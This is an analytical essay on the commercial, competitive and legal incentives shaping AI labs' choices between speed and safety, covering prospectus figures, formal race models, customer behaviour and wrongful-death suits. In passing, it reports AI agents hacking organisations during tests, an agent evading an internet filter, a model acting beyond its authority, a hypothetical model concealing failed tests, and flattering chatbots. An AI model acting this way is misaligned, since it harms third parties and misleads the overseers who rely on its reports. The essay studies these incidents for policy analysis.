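| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Launch | Possible help with biological weapons | A 2023 promise about ASL-4 | Anthropic called the promise outdated |
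| Mythos, February to June 2026 | Safety, chosen beforehand | Risk of misuse | Part of a lead of several months | General release in June |
| OpenAI training pause, August 2026 | Safety, after an incident | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks of some training | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic environments, summer 2026 | Safety, after an incident | Claude had hacked three organisations | Several weeks of some training | Work on the environments continued in November |
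| Meta's Muse delay, 2026 | Safety, trigger unclear | Safety and security concerns | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's wider pause, September 2026 | Safety, after an incident | An agent evaded an internet filter | Most work on its strongest models | At least partly over by November |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Safety, found in tests | The model exceeded its authority | An October launch | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
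| Anthropic release pause, autumn 2026 | Safety, chosen beforehand | Weak misuse classifiers | Some launches | No announced end |
| Anthropic pretraining, November 2026 | Safety, chosen beforehand | Weight security and alignment | At least six weeks | In force until January or later |

The number of rows in each group is poor evidence that safety now usually wins, because the two kinds of case become public in different ways. Most of the cases in which safety came first are public because the company announced them. Those in which the launch came first mostly became known because employees talked to reporters, users complained, or someone noticed a missing document. Companies have good reason to announce that they were careful, but no reason to announce that they hurried.

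Unannounced delays are also hard to see because labs rarely publish their schedules. If the invented lab had let its head of alignment retrain snapshot A, the customers who had been promised a model on the 14th would have noticed. Without that promise, the model would have come out the following month, and nobody outside the lab would have known it was late. Anthropic's training delay became public in October because the company was about to sell shares and had to describe its risks to investors, a duty most AI developers did not have that month.

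Incidents can also stay hidden for months. KTVU reports that Gemini hacked into three companies during a security test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. During those four months, the public had no way to tell whether the incident had delayed any models.

The most useful alignment work may cause no delay. When an engineer corrects a bad reward early in development, the model is ready on schedule and the lab has no delay to announce. A lab that does this well would have fewer delays to cite as evidence of caution than one that finds its faults in the week before a launch.

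## Incentives that favour speed, scores and launches

When a lab launches a model late, its managers can count the sales it lost and the places it dropped on a leaderboard, but not any accidents the delay prevented. This makes it harder for them to resist the pressure for speed that comes from customers, investors, job candidates and rivals.

The most detailed evidence about money comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Its figures deserve more trust than its warnings, because a risk on the list may not worry the managers much. The IPO researcher Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before a share sale.

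### New models and revenue

Over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from model versions it had released in the previous six months. *Anthropic's S-1* (OnlyCFO, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, which a company can build once and sell for several years.

The 80% figure overstates what the new models added. When Anthropic releases a better Claude, many of the customers who switch to it would otherwise have kept paying for the old one, at least for a while. But customers who switch models that quickly could also switch to a rival. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that many large clients have no long-term contract and that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

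Growth rates are better evidence that a strong model brings in new money. Anthropic named Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, among the reasons its quarterly revenue growth rose from 48% to 132%, according to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026). Growth then fell to about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, based on the revenue figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz attributes the fall largely to the models. He writes that customers disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Neither change isolates the effect of the models, since Anthropic also launched its office agent, Claude Cowork, in January 2026, and some people attribute the summer slowdown to the season.

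Falling prices add to the pressure, because a lab can charge a premium only while its model is clearly better than cheaper ones. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July and that Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% in September. Open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months. In August they handled more than half the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel, but Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending there. Customers evidently pay far more for the model they consider best, so a lab has a lot of revenue to lose if its model stops being the best.

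A manager can estimate what a delay would cost. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise that by 10%, each week of waiting costs $130 million in revenue. For a company of that size, the three weeks that the head of alignment wanted for retraining snapshot A would cost about $390 million. She can report how often the model conceals failed tests, but she has no dollar figure to compare with the cost of the delay.

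Advertising also makes product launches harder to reschedule. Anthropic spent $147 million on advertising in 2025, up from $33 million the year before, and attributed the rise to media and public relations for product launches. Once a company has booked a campaign, moving the launch date costs more and involves more people.

### Using Claude to build Claude

A delayed model also can't help its developers build the next one. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports from the amended prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. From April onwards, the value of staff's monthly Claude usage, at the prices customers pay, exceeded the company's monthly personnel costs, excluding shares. Anthropic told investors that this use of compute was "continuously accelerating our pace of development".

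The list price of that usage is higher than Anthropic's cost of providing it, and writing 45 times as much code per engineer as in 2024 doesn't mean making 45 times as much progress. But even a modest speed-up matters. If a new model makes research 20% faster, a company that keeps it from researchers for six weeks loses about one week of work at the new speed. This slightly delays the next model and the ones after it.

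Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that this loop, in which each model helps build its successor, is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that the company also warns that AI-assisted research may advance its models' capabilities faster than its safety and alignment work. Flaws in one model could pass to the next and be hard to find. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

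Anthropic says its safety framework and investment in safety techniques will let it manage the danger. That may be right, but the incentives favour speed, because faster coding appears in this quarter's figures while a flaw that passes between models might not be discovered for years.

### How long a lead lasts

According to Epoch AI, the top position on its Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

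If a lab's model would lead for seven weeks before a rival's next release, launching it six weeks late would cut that lead to one week, provided the rival kept to its schedule. A delay as long as the six-week one Anthropic announced in November 2026 would use up most of a typical lead if it pushed the launch back by the full six weeks.

Missing a turn at the top may matter less than this suggests. Some new leaders are ahead by only a fraction of a point, which is less than the uncertainty in the scores, and few companies change their coding assistant every seven weeks. A lab that misses one turn can also expect another soon.

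Short leads make caution harder mainly because labs are repeatedly tempted to rush. A lab that held the lead for two years could choose a quiet month to retrain a model. If the lead changes every seven weeks, some rival is always about to launch, so every month seems like a bad time for a delay.

### Compute booked in advance

Labs rent much of their computing capacity years before they know how much of it customers will use. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic had signed contracts worth about $895 billion by early November, almost all for compute and related infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion over the same period, so its revenue needs to keep growing to cover these payments and its other costs.

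Anthropic's customers can cut their spending much faster than Anthropic can cut what it pays for computing capacity. The company will pay SpaceXAI alone about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). It will owe the same amount whether or not it is training a new model, which gives executives a reason to keep the chips in use and release the next product soon.

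A six-week delay would cost less than the $4.3 billion, however, because the chips can do other work. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. This spending was a main reason for its operating loss of $567 million. While Anthropic is so short of chips, postponing a training run might even save it money by reducing these rentals.

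Anthropic can also afford to wait. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. KTVU reports that the share sale in November raised $81 billion, part of which went to existing shareholders. A smaller lab with the same ratio of rent to revenue but no such reserve would find it much harder to explain a delay to its lenders.

Public shareholders now watch each launch too. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and had settled at about $1.3 trillion by the end of November. Shareholders cannot vote the founders out, because a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. But shareholders can sell, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money or pay staff in shares.

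### Recruitment

Researchers can choose between labs, and many want to work on the best model with as many chips as possible. Mark Zuckerberg told The Information in July 2025 that the people he was recruiting asked for the fewest people reporting to them and the most GPUs. A lab that uses chips for alignment experiments has fewer to offer a candidate who wants to train large models.

Pay adds to these incentives. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. Even so, a lab that wants to keep such people needs shares that they expect to rise in value.

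Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion in share-based pay in the first half of 2026. Spread over the roughly 5,300 people it employed in September, that is more than $400,000 each for six months. An engineer with that much of her pay in shares has a personal reason to want a launch to go ahead, even if nobody pressures her. She also has a reason to avoid a disaster that would wipe out the shares' value, but she will probably think about that less often than about the next release.

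### Advertising and engagement

The economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 after two years there, in the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay explaining her decision, she objected to basing advertising on what people tell a chatbot, including their medical fears, relationship problems and beliefs about God. She argued that people told ChatGPT these things because they thought it had no other agenda, and that advertising based on them could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. She does not think advertising is wrong in itself, and she accepts that AI is expensive to run.

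OpenAI has said that advertisements will not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it does not optimise for the time people spend on ChatGPT. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow the company's rules but worried about later ones, because a company that depends on advertising revenue has a strong reason to weaken the rules that limit it. Her example is Facebook, which early on promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, and gradually dropped both.

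Good conduct in the first year neither confirms nor refutes this forecast. The best evidence for it predates the advertisements. OpenAI was selling subscriptions when it released the flattering GPT-4o update, and it already found it hard to resist giving users what they enjoy. This also weakens the case against advertising in particular, since removing the advertisements would leave much of the temptation to please users in place.

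Hitzig suggests that businesses that profit from AI could subsidise free access for everyone else, or that a company could keep advertising but give an independent body binding power over how it uses conversations. The second idea is more likely to work for alignment too, because the people judging the model's behaviour would not depend on the revenue.

Claude carries no advertisements, but Anthropic earns more when people use it more. Usage fees made up $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026. This is a healthier incentive than selling attention, because a business that pays by the task will notice if the tasks are useless. But charging for usage still favours an agent that keeps working over one that stops to ask permission. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it persisted beyond what users had authorised.

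### Google and Meta in 2025

Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising on older products. Neither needed a new AI model to cover its costs in 2025, but their leaders still pressed for speed.

In February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin sent a memo to staff working on Gemini. The New York Times reported that he called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot of productivity" and said that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot". According to The Verge, he also complained that Google's products had too many filters, and said the company couldn't keep building "nanny products" and should trust its users.

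Brin's complaint about the filters had merit. A chatbot that refuses harmless questions fails its users, and Gemini had been declining even simple ones about elections. The complaint was about safeguards rather than alignment, and a lab can remove a silly refusal without making its model less honest. But staff read it alongside the call to race, in one memo from a founder with great power over the company. An engineer who wanted another week of tests now had to argue against that call as well as against her manager. Four weeks later Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. The memo may not have affected this, since the launch was probably already in preparation.

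CNBC reported in May 2025 that Meta had given its long-term research laboratory, FAIR, lower priority than the group that built generative AI products. FAIR did little alignment research, so this is evidence that Meta was favouring products over long-term research in general. NPR reported in the same month that Meta planned to have AI carry out up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks. People had done most of these reviews until then. Under the plan, product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep people for new and complicated ones. That is a sensible use of reviewers' time if Meta sorts the cases correctly, but the sorting depends on the product teams' own answers.

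The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Zuckerberg had pushed for looser limits on Meta's chatbots, saying that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. If the report is right, he pushed because he remembered losing young users to rivals.

### Credit for scores and for accidents avoided

Suppose an engineer raises a model's coding score by three points. The result appears that afternoon with her team's name on it. A colleague changes a training reward in a way that cuts the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1% per launch. Over ten launches, his change raises the chance of having no accident from 82% to 90%. The lab will most likely have no accident with or without the change, so he can't show that it made a difference.

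His work may still be worth more than hers. If an accident would cost the company $5 billion, he has saved it an average of $50 million per launch. That saving doesn't appear in the company's accounts, and after several years without an accident, someone will ask whether the company needs his team.

Other industries have the same problem. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman of MIT described it in their 2001 article *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. When a factory is behind schedule, its workers can skip maintenance and produce more that week, but the machines deteriorate later. Managers see output rise soon after they apply pressure, conclude that pressure works, and apply more when the breakdowns begin. A lab that skips a week of auditing to make a launch date learns the same misleading lesson, because most launches go well whether or not anyone audits them.

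Bonuses can make this worse. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. The more the employer pays for the measured task, the more effort the worker takes away from the other. If the second task matters enough, the employer may do better to pay a flat salary. This is an argument against a lab paying its coding team by its score, even when the score measures coding well.

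Measuring alignment helps only with faults that someone has thought to test for. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had a test on which Astra behaved far better than Sol, so the engineers responsible could take credit for the difference. They would have received much less credit for the same work before the attack.

### The race model

The best-known formal account of these pressures is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2013 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

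Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

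Suppose lab A has a capability of 0.8 and lab B has 0.6, both labs know this, and each regards the other's victory as a disaster. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, its racing score (capability minus safety) is 0.3. B can beat that with any safety level below 0.3, and it prefers a nearly 30% chance of a safe victory to certain defeat. A therefore has to cut its safety to 0.2, which raises its score to 0.6, and B can't beat that even with no safety at all. A wins, with an 80% chance of disaster.

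If the enmity is halved to 0.5, A can choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives it a score of 0.4. B would have to set its safety level below 0.2 to win, but it now gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from letting A win, so it has no reason to try. The chance of disaster falls to 60%. The highest safety level A can choose and still win is its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 0.2, that is 0.2/0.2 = 1, so A can be completely safe.

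If neither lab knows its own capability or the other's, then with μ = 1 and full enmity, both choose a safety level of 0.5. At that level, cutting safety by 0.01 raises a lab's chance of winning by one percentage point, which gains it 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. But the lab would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 less safe, so it also loses 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The gain and loss are equal, so neither lab benefits from changing its safety level. In the same case with n teams and enmity e, each team chooses s = μ/(ne). A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)). In both formulas, s cannot exceed 1.

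These formulas give the following average chances of disaster:

| Race | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Three teams, full enmity | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Three teams, half enmity | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| Two teams, full enmity, skill counts double (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

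A third team makes every race in the table more dangerous, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own victory unsafe. But if teams know only their own capability and enmity is below one in seven, a third team slightly reduces the risk, because the best of three teams is usually more capable than the best of two and can take more precautions and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that knowing more about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak will take more risks with safety, and stronger teams must then cut their own precautions to stay ahead. The table supports this for teams that learn their own capability, but learning about rivals has mixed effects. With half enmity, it lowers the risk because a team that knows it is far ahead can take more precautions.

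Leaderboards put real labs close to the last column, although each lab also has unreleased models that its rivals can't see. The model predicts that a lab will be more careful when it has a long lead. In one good example, Anthropic held Mythos back for four months in 2026, when it believed it was several months ahead.

### Replies to the race model

The model assumes one race with one winner, but the top position has changed hands 17 times, and a lab in second place can keep selling. Falling behind is therefore less damaging than in the model, and a lab risks less by being cautious. The assumption would become more realistic if AI began to improve itself so quickly that no other lab could catch the leader, which is one reason the loop in Anthropic's business plan matters so much.

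The model also assumes that each increase in safety slows development by the same amount. Much alignment work slows it less than that, and the alignment work on InstructGPT improved the product. When a precaution causes no delay, even hostile competitors have no reason to skip it. The model applies best to precautions that cause long delays, such as holding back a finished AI system.

Its teams can't talk to one another either. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who were all working with OpenAI at the time, addressed that point in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They agree that competition can make companies invest too little in safety, but deny that a company must be better off rushing no matter what the others do. A company may prefer to be careful if it expects the others to be careful too.

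In a hypothetical game between two labs, each gets a payoff of 4 if both are careful and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 3 and the careful one gets 1. If a lab thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p + (1 − p) from being careful and 3p + 2(1 − p) from rushing, so being careful is better when p is above one half. If something such as customer loyalty during a delay raises the lone careful lab's payoff from 1 to 1.5, that threshold falls to one third.

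Askell and colleagues argue that AI companies cooperate more readily when they trust each other to do the same, and that letting outsiders inspect a lab, for example, can make that trust reasonable. Cooperation is also easier if companies gain more when everyone is careful, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by rushing alone, and suffer more if all of them rush. They suggest joint research on safety problems and more outside oversight.

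Events in 2026 fit this account fairly well. When Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. But such a promise requires little sacrifice. Slowing down would require more, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not do it unless the rest of the industry does. A lab that would like to be careful but puts p below its threshold would behave this way.

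In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe (2022) modelled races in which making the technology safer can raise the total risk, because competitors respond by taking more chances.

Suppose a careful launch has a 5% chance of disaster and a rushed one 40%. The lab in second place can win only by rushing. It values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's at 0.7, and a disaster at 0. Rushing is worth 0.6 to it, and letting the careful leader win is worth 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, so it holds back and the world faces a 5% risk. Then a research breakthrough halves the risk of both kinds of launch. Rushing is now worth 0.8, and letting the leader win is worth about 0.68. The second lab therefore rushes, and the risk to the world rises to 20% despite the breakthrough.

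Alignment research doesn't always have this effect. If the breakthrough had cut the danger of a rushed launch to 4%, the second lab would still have rushed, but the world would have been safer than before. Partial progress is dangerous when it makes a rushed launch tempting but not yet safe.

Another objection is that the race is partly a belief that the labs create. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race exists, because it encourages people to cut corners, makes rivals look like enemies, and may lead others to start racing.

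Brin's memo could have had this effect inside Google. Amodei also uses the idea, writing that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Yet by his own estimate in Mathur, Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, so a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The rivals who could overtake Anthropic in six weeks are in the United States. Fear of China is therefore a much better argument against a long American pause than against six weeks of extra alignment work.

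The race has a basis in fact, since customers do switch and leads are short. But enmity in the race model depends entirely on what the labs think of each other. In the example of lab A and lab B, the leader can be completely safe when enmity is 0.2. If the staff of both labs come to believe that the other's victory would be a catastrophe, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 80%, even though the technology and the lead are unchanged.

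## Incentives that favour alignment

On 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, Mark Zuckerberg argued on X that labs already have good reasons to align their models. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote, according to Business Today's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t need to slow down*.

His argument comes down to this:

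1. People will not use agents that do not act as they intend.
2. People can tell which agents those are.
3. A developer whose model causes harm bears the loss.
4. Competition therefore rewards labs that align their models.

Zuckerberg said that people will reject badly aligned agents. This argument depends on people being able to tell a well-aligned agent from a badly aligned one, which he did not claim they can do. The Free Press Journal reports that he also pointed to labs' liability for harm. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made the same case about customers, writing that people and businesses "will move to more aligned options". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also expects market pressure to hold companies to account, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

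As evidence, Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months to work on safety and security, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. He also said Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving users instead of racing towards self-improving AI. That may be a sensible precaution, but serving users earns Meta money, so it is not a sacrifice for alignment.

### What customers notice

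The argument that commercial incentives favour alignment works well for failures that annoy a customer straight away. If an agent books the wrong flight or ignores an instruction, the customer will soon try another one. Fixing such faults improves the lab's product, which is one reason the alignment tax is sometimes zero or negative.

But following customers' preferences doesn't always lead a lab to a better-aligned model, because users don't always reject one that misbehaves. The people who tried OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 seemed to like it, while expert testers had doubts. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users complained that the company brought the old model back for paying subscribers within days. Some preferred how it wrote, but others missed a companion that agreed with them.

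Customers also have trouble spotting faults that a model hides. In the invented case of the two snapshots, A conceals failed tests in 5% of long tasks and B in 1%. If a buyer gives each model 40 long tasks and reruns every test herself, she has about a three-in-four chance of finding more concealed failures in A. That takes days of work, whereas she can look up A's three-point lead on the coding benchmark in a minute.

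Testing doesn't help customers detect rare failures. Suppose an agent deletes something valuable once in 100,000 tasks, at an average cost of $50,000. That costs customers an average of 50 cents per task, so a customer who knew this would pay up to 50 cents more per task for an agent that never did it. But a firm that runs 1,000 tasks a year has only a 1% chance of seeing a deletion in a year. Almost every customer will therefore conclude that the agent is safe and won't pay extra for a safer one. The lab, which may run hundreds of millions of tasks a year, can easily measure the rate.

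Other failures take time to appear. If an agent leaves a security hole in a program, an attacker may find it a year later. By then the customer has probably changed models several times and may not know which one wrote the code.

The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). If buyers of used cars can't tell good ones from bad, they won't pay extra for a good one, so people with good cars stop selling them. Independent testing can help, and Zuckerberg says he wants more of it. Published grades, such as those in the AI Safety Index, also put some reputational pressure on labs. But outside testers can report only the faults they have the access and time to find.

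### Do buyers switch over safety?

Buyers' behaviour only partly supports Zuckerberg's argument. After Grok praised Hitler on X in July 2025, WIRED reported that the General Services Administration, which buys for American federal agencies, had dropped xAI from a planned deal, as his argument would predict. But the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million within a week of the posts, and the General Services Administration signed its own deal with the company that September, so the bad publicity delayed xAI by a couple of months with one customer.

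Large buyers can also punish a lab for being strict. In February 2026 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude because Anthropic would not let the military use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about safeguards on what customers may do with a model, not about alignment, but executives will remember it when deciding whether to refuse a customer's demand.

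On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. The company's revenue for the quarter was still 47% higher than in the previous one, and MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* reports that more than 11,900 customers had spent at least $100,000 over a year. Growth slowed that quarter, so some buyers may have left or held back, but most evidently stayed. They may have reasoned that Claude had attacked other organisations during a test and had not harmed their own.

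### When other people bear the cost

By that reasoning, Zuckerberg's argument is weakest when an agent does exactly what its user wants and still hurts someone else. A fraudster, for example, wants an agent that is good at fraud. Even when no user wants the harm, the victim may not be a customer who can punish the developer by leaving.

On 10 August, Mark Zuckerberg published a long essay calling concentrated power the biggest risk from AI. Days earlier, a Meta model had hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Choosing a better-aligned model would not have protected that company or Hugging Face, because neither had chosen the model that attacked it.

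Competition gives a developer little reason to prevent harm to strangers unless its customers care about them. The developer bears the loss only if a court or regulator makes it pay. Zuckerberg says labs face "significant liability", so his argument depends heavily on what the courts do.

### The wrongful-death suits

The best-known early case concerned Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had formed a close attachment to one of its chatbots. She alleged that Character.AI lacked proper safety measures and had not responded adequately when he talked about harming himself.

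In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech, which might have protected the company from the claims. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others. The Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) reports that the founders now work at Google, which had previously said that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google never had a role in designing or managing its models.

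Other labs learned from Garcia's case that such a claim can survive an early challenge, but the parties settled without disclosing the terms, so the labs did not learn what losing would cost. The settlement also came before a court could decide whether the chatbot's design had caused the death.

In OpenAI's best-known case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had given him detailed information about methods and that OpenAI had put profit ahead of child safety. OpenAI responded that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death, and that its terms forbid asking for advice on suicide. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company also said the complaint quoted his conversations selectively. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT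 in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

Courts will have to decide when that defence applies. If they accept it widely, labs will pay for fewer of the harms that begin with a user's request. The defence would not help a lab whose agents attack another company during the lab's own tests, because no user misused anything.

Another case involves a victim who was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, and both estates have sued, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that on 13 April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg let the case brought by Soelberg's estate continue alongside his mother's in a state court, rejecting OpenAI's argument that the two overlapped too much. He did not rule on whether OpenAI is to blame.

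The number of claims is growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that many of their claims echo ones Meta had recently settled over social media. That week Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) still called it an open question whether the law could hold the company responsible.

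### What liability can buy

Companies have already changed their products in response to the lawsuits. Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. After the Raines sued, OpenAI barred ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, though Thubron reports that the company relaxed some restrictions on mental health a month later. These changes are mostly safeguards. A lab can keep teenagers out of a chat service without making the model any less likely to encourage an adult's delusions.

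Liability could affect alignment more directly, because it makes a company pay for a fault. In the last section, the head of alignment wanted three weeks to retrain snapshot A, a delay that would cost a company of Anthropic's size about $390 million in revenue. Suppose retraining would lower the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The delay would save the company money only if the accident would cost it more than $39 billion. A hundred verdicts of $50 million each would total $5 billion, well below that threshold.

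A cheaper precaution is easier to justify. Correcting a reward early in training might take $10,000 of an engineer's time. If that gives the same one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of an accident, it is worth doing whenever the accident would cost more than $1 million. Current levels of liability therefore give labs a good reason to fix faults early, but only a weak reason to delay a valuable launch.

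A company also can't pay out more than it has. The legal scholar Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a startup has assets of $1 billion and runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million, but the startup can lose at most $1 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. It will spend far too little on prevention, even if the courts work perfectly.

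An AI company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026 after lawsuits and trouble earning revenue. Families who sue it now may struggle to collect damages. Anthropic has $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay for almost any ordinary accident but not for the worst ones its prospectus describes.

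### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in changing what labs must do. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, try attacking them, secure them and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or about $1 billion for Anthropic, based on the $35 billion of revenue that *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German stock-market article, gives for the year to September. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about critical incidents. They must also follow their own framework, but they decide how strict to make it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which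 takes effect in January 2027, is similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy, which limits what they can sell there but not how they train models.

An executive may still hesitate to launch a model if she has to publish an embarrassing result. But none of these laws limits how often a model may conceal a failed test, so the lab that released snapshot A could comply by publishing its 5% figure.

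### Staff who object

Labs depend on a small number of skilled people, some of whom care a great deal about safety. In July 2026, lab staff voiced their concerns in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei's essay in September had almost the same title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The similarity suggests the letter had some influence on the debate, though OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face that July, which gave every executive a reason to reconsider.

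Other staff resigned, including Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic until February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that "the world is in peril". Scripps News reports that he also found it hard to make sure the organisation's principles guided its actions. He named no particular decision, so outsiders can't check the complaint or tell what Anthropic should have done differently.

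Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over the dangers of AI, shortly before Amodei's essay. Mowshowitz thinks his departure was the tipping point that led others to speak out. Nolan reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke at a protest outside its headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement (using AI models to build more capable successors). Eleven days later Amodei asked lawmakers to limit it, which is less than the protesters wanted.

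David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned around the end of September, disputes an assumption that Zuckerberg and Huang share. Huang calls safety an engineering problem, which suggests that a company with enough reason to solve it will do so. Robinson told the journalist Ezra Klein that alignment is a science problem and that "we don't know how" to solve it. If he is right, models may be misaligned even when customers demand aligned ones and labs sincerely want to supply them.

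### The dismissals at OpenAI

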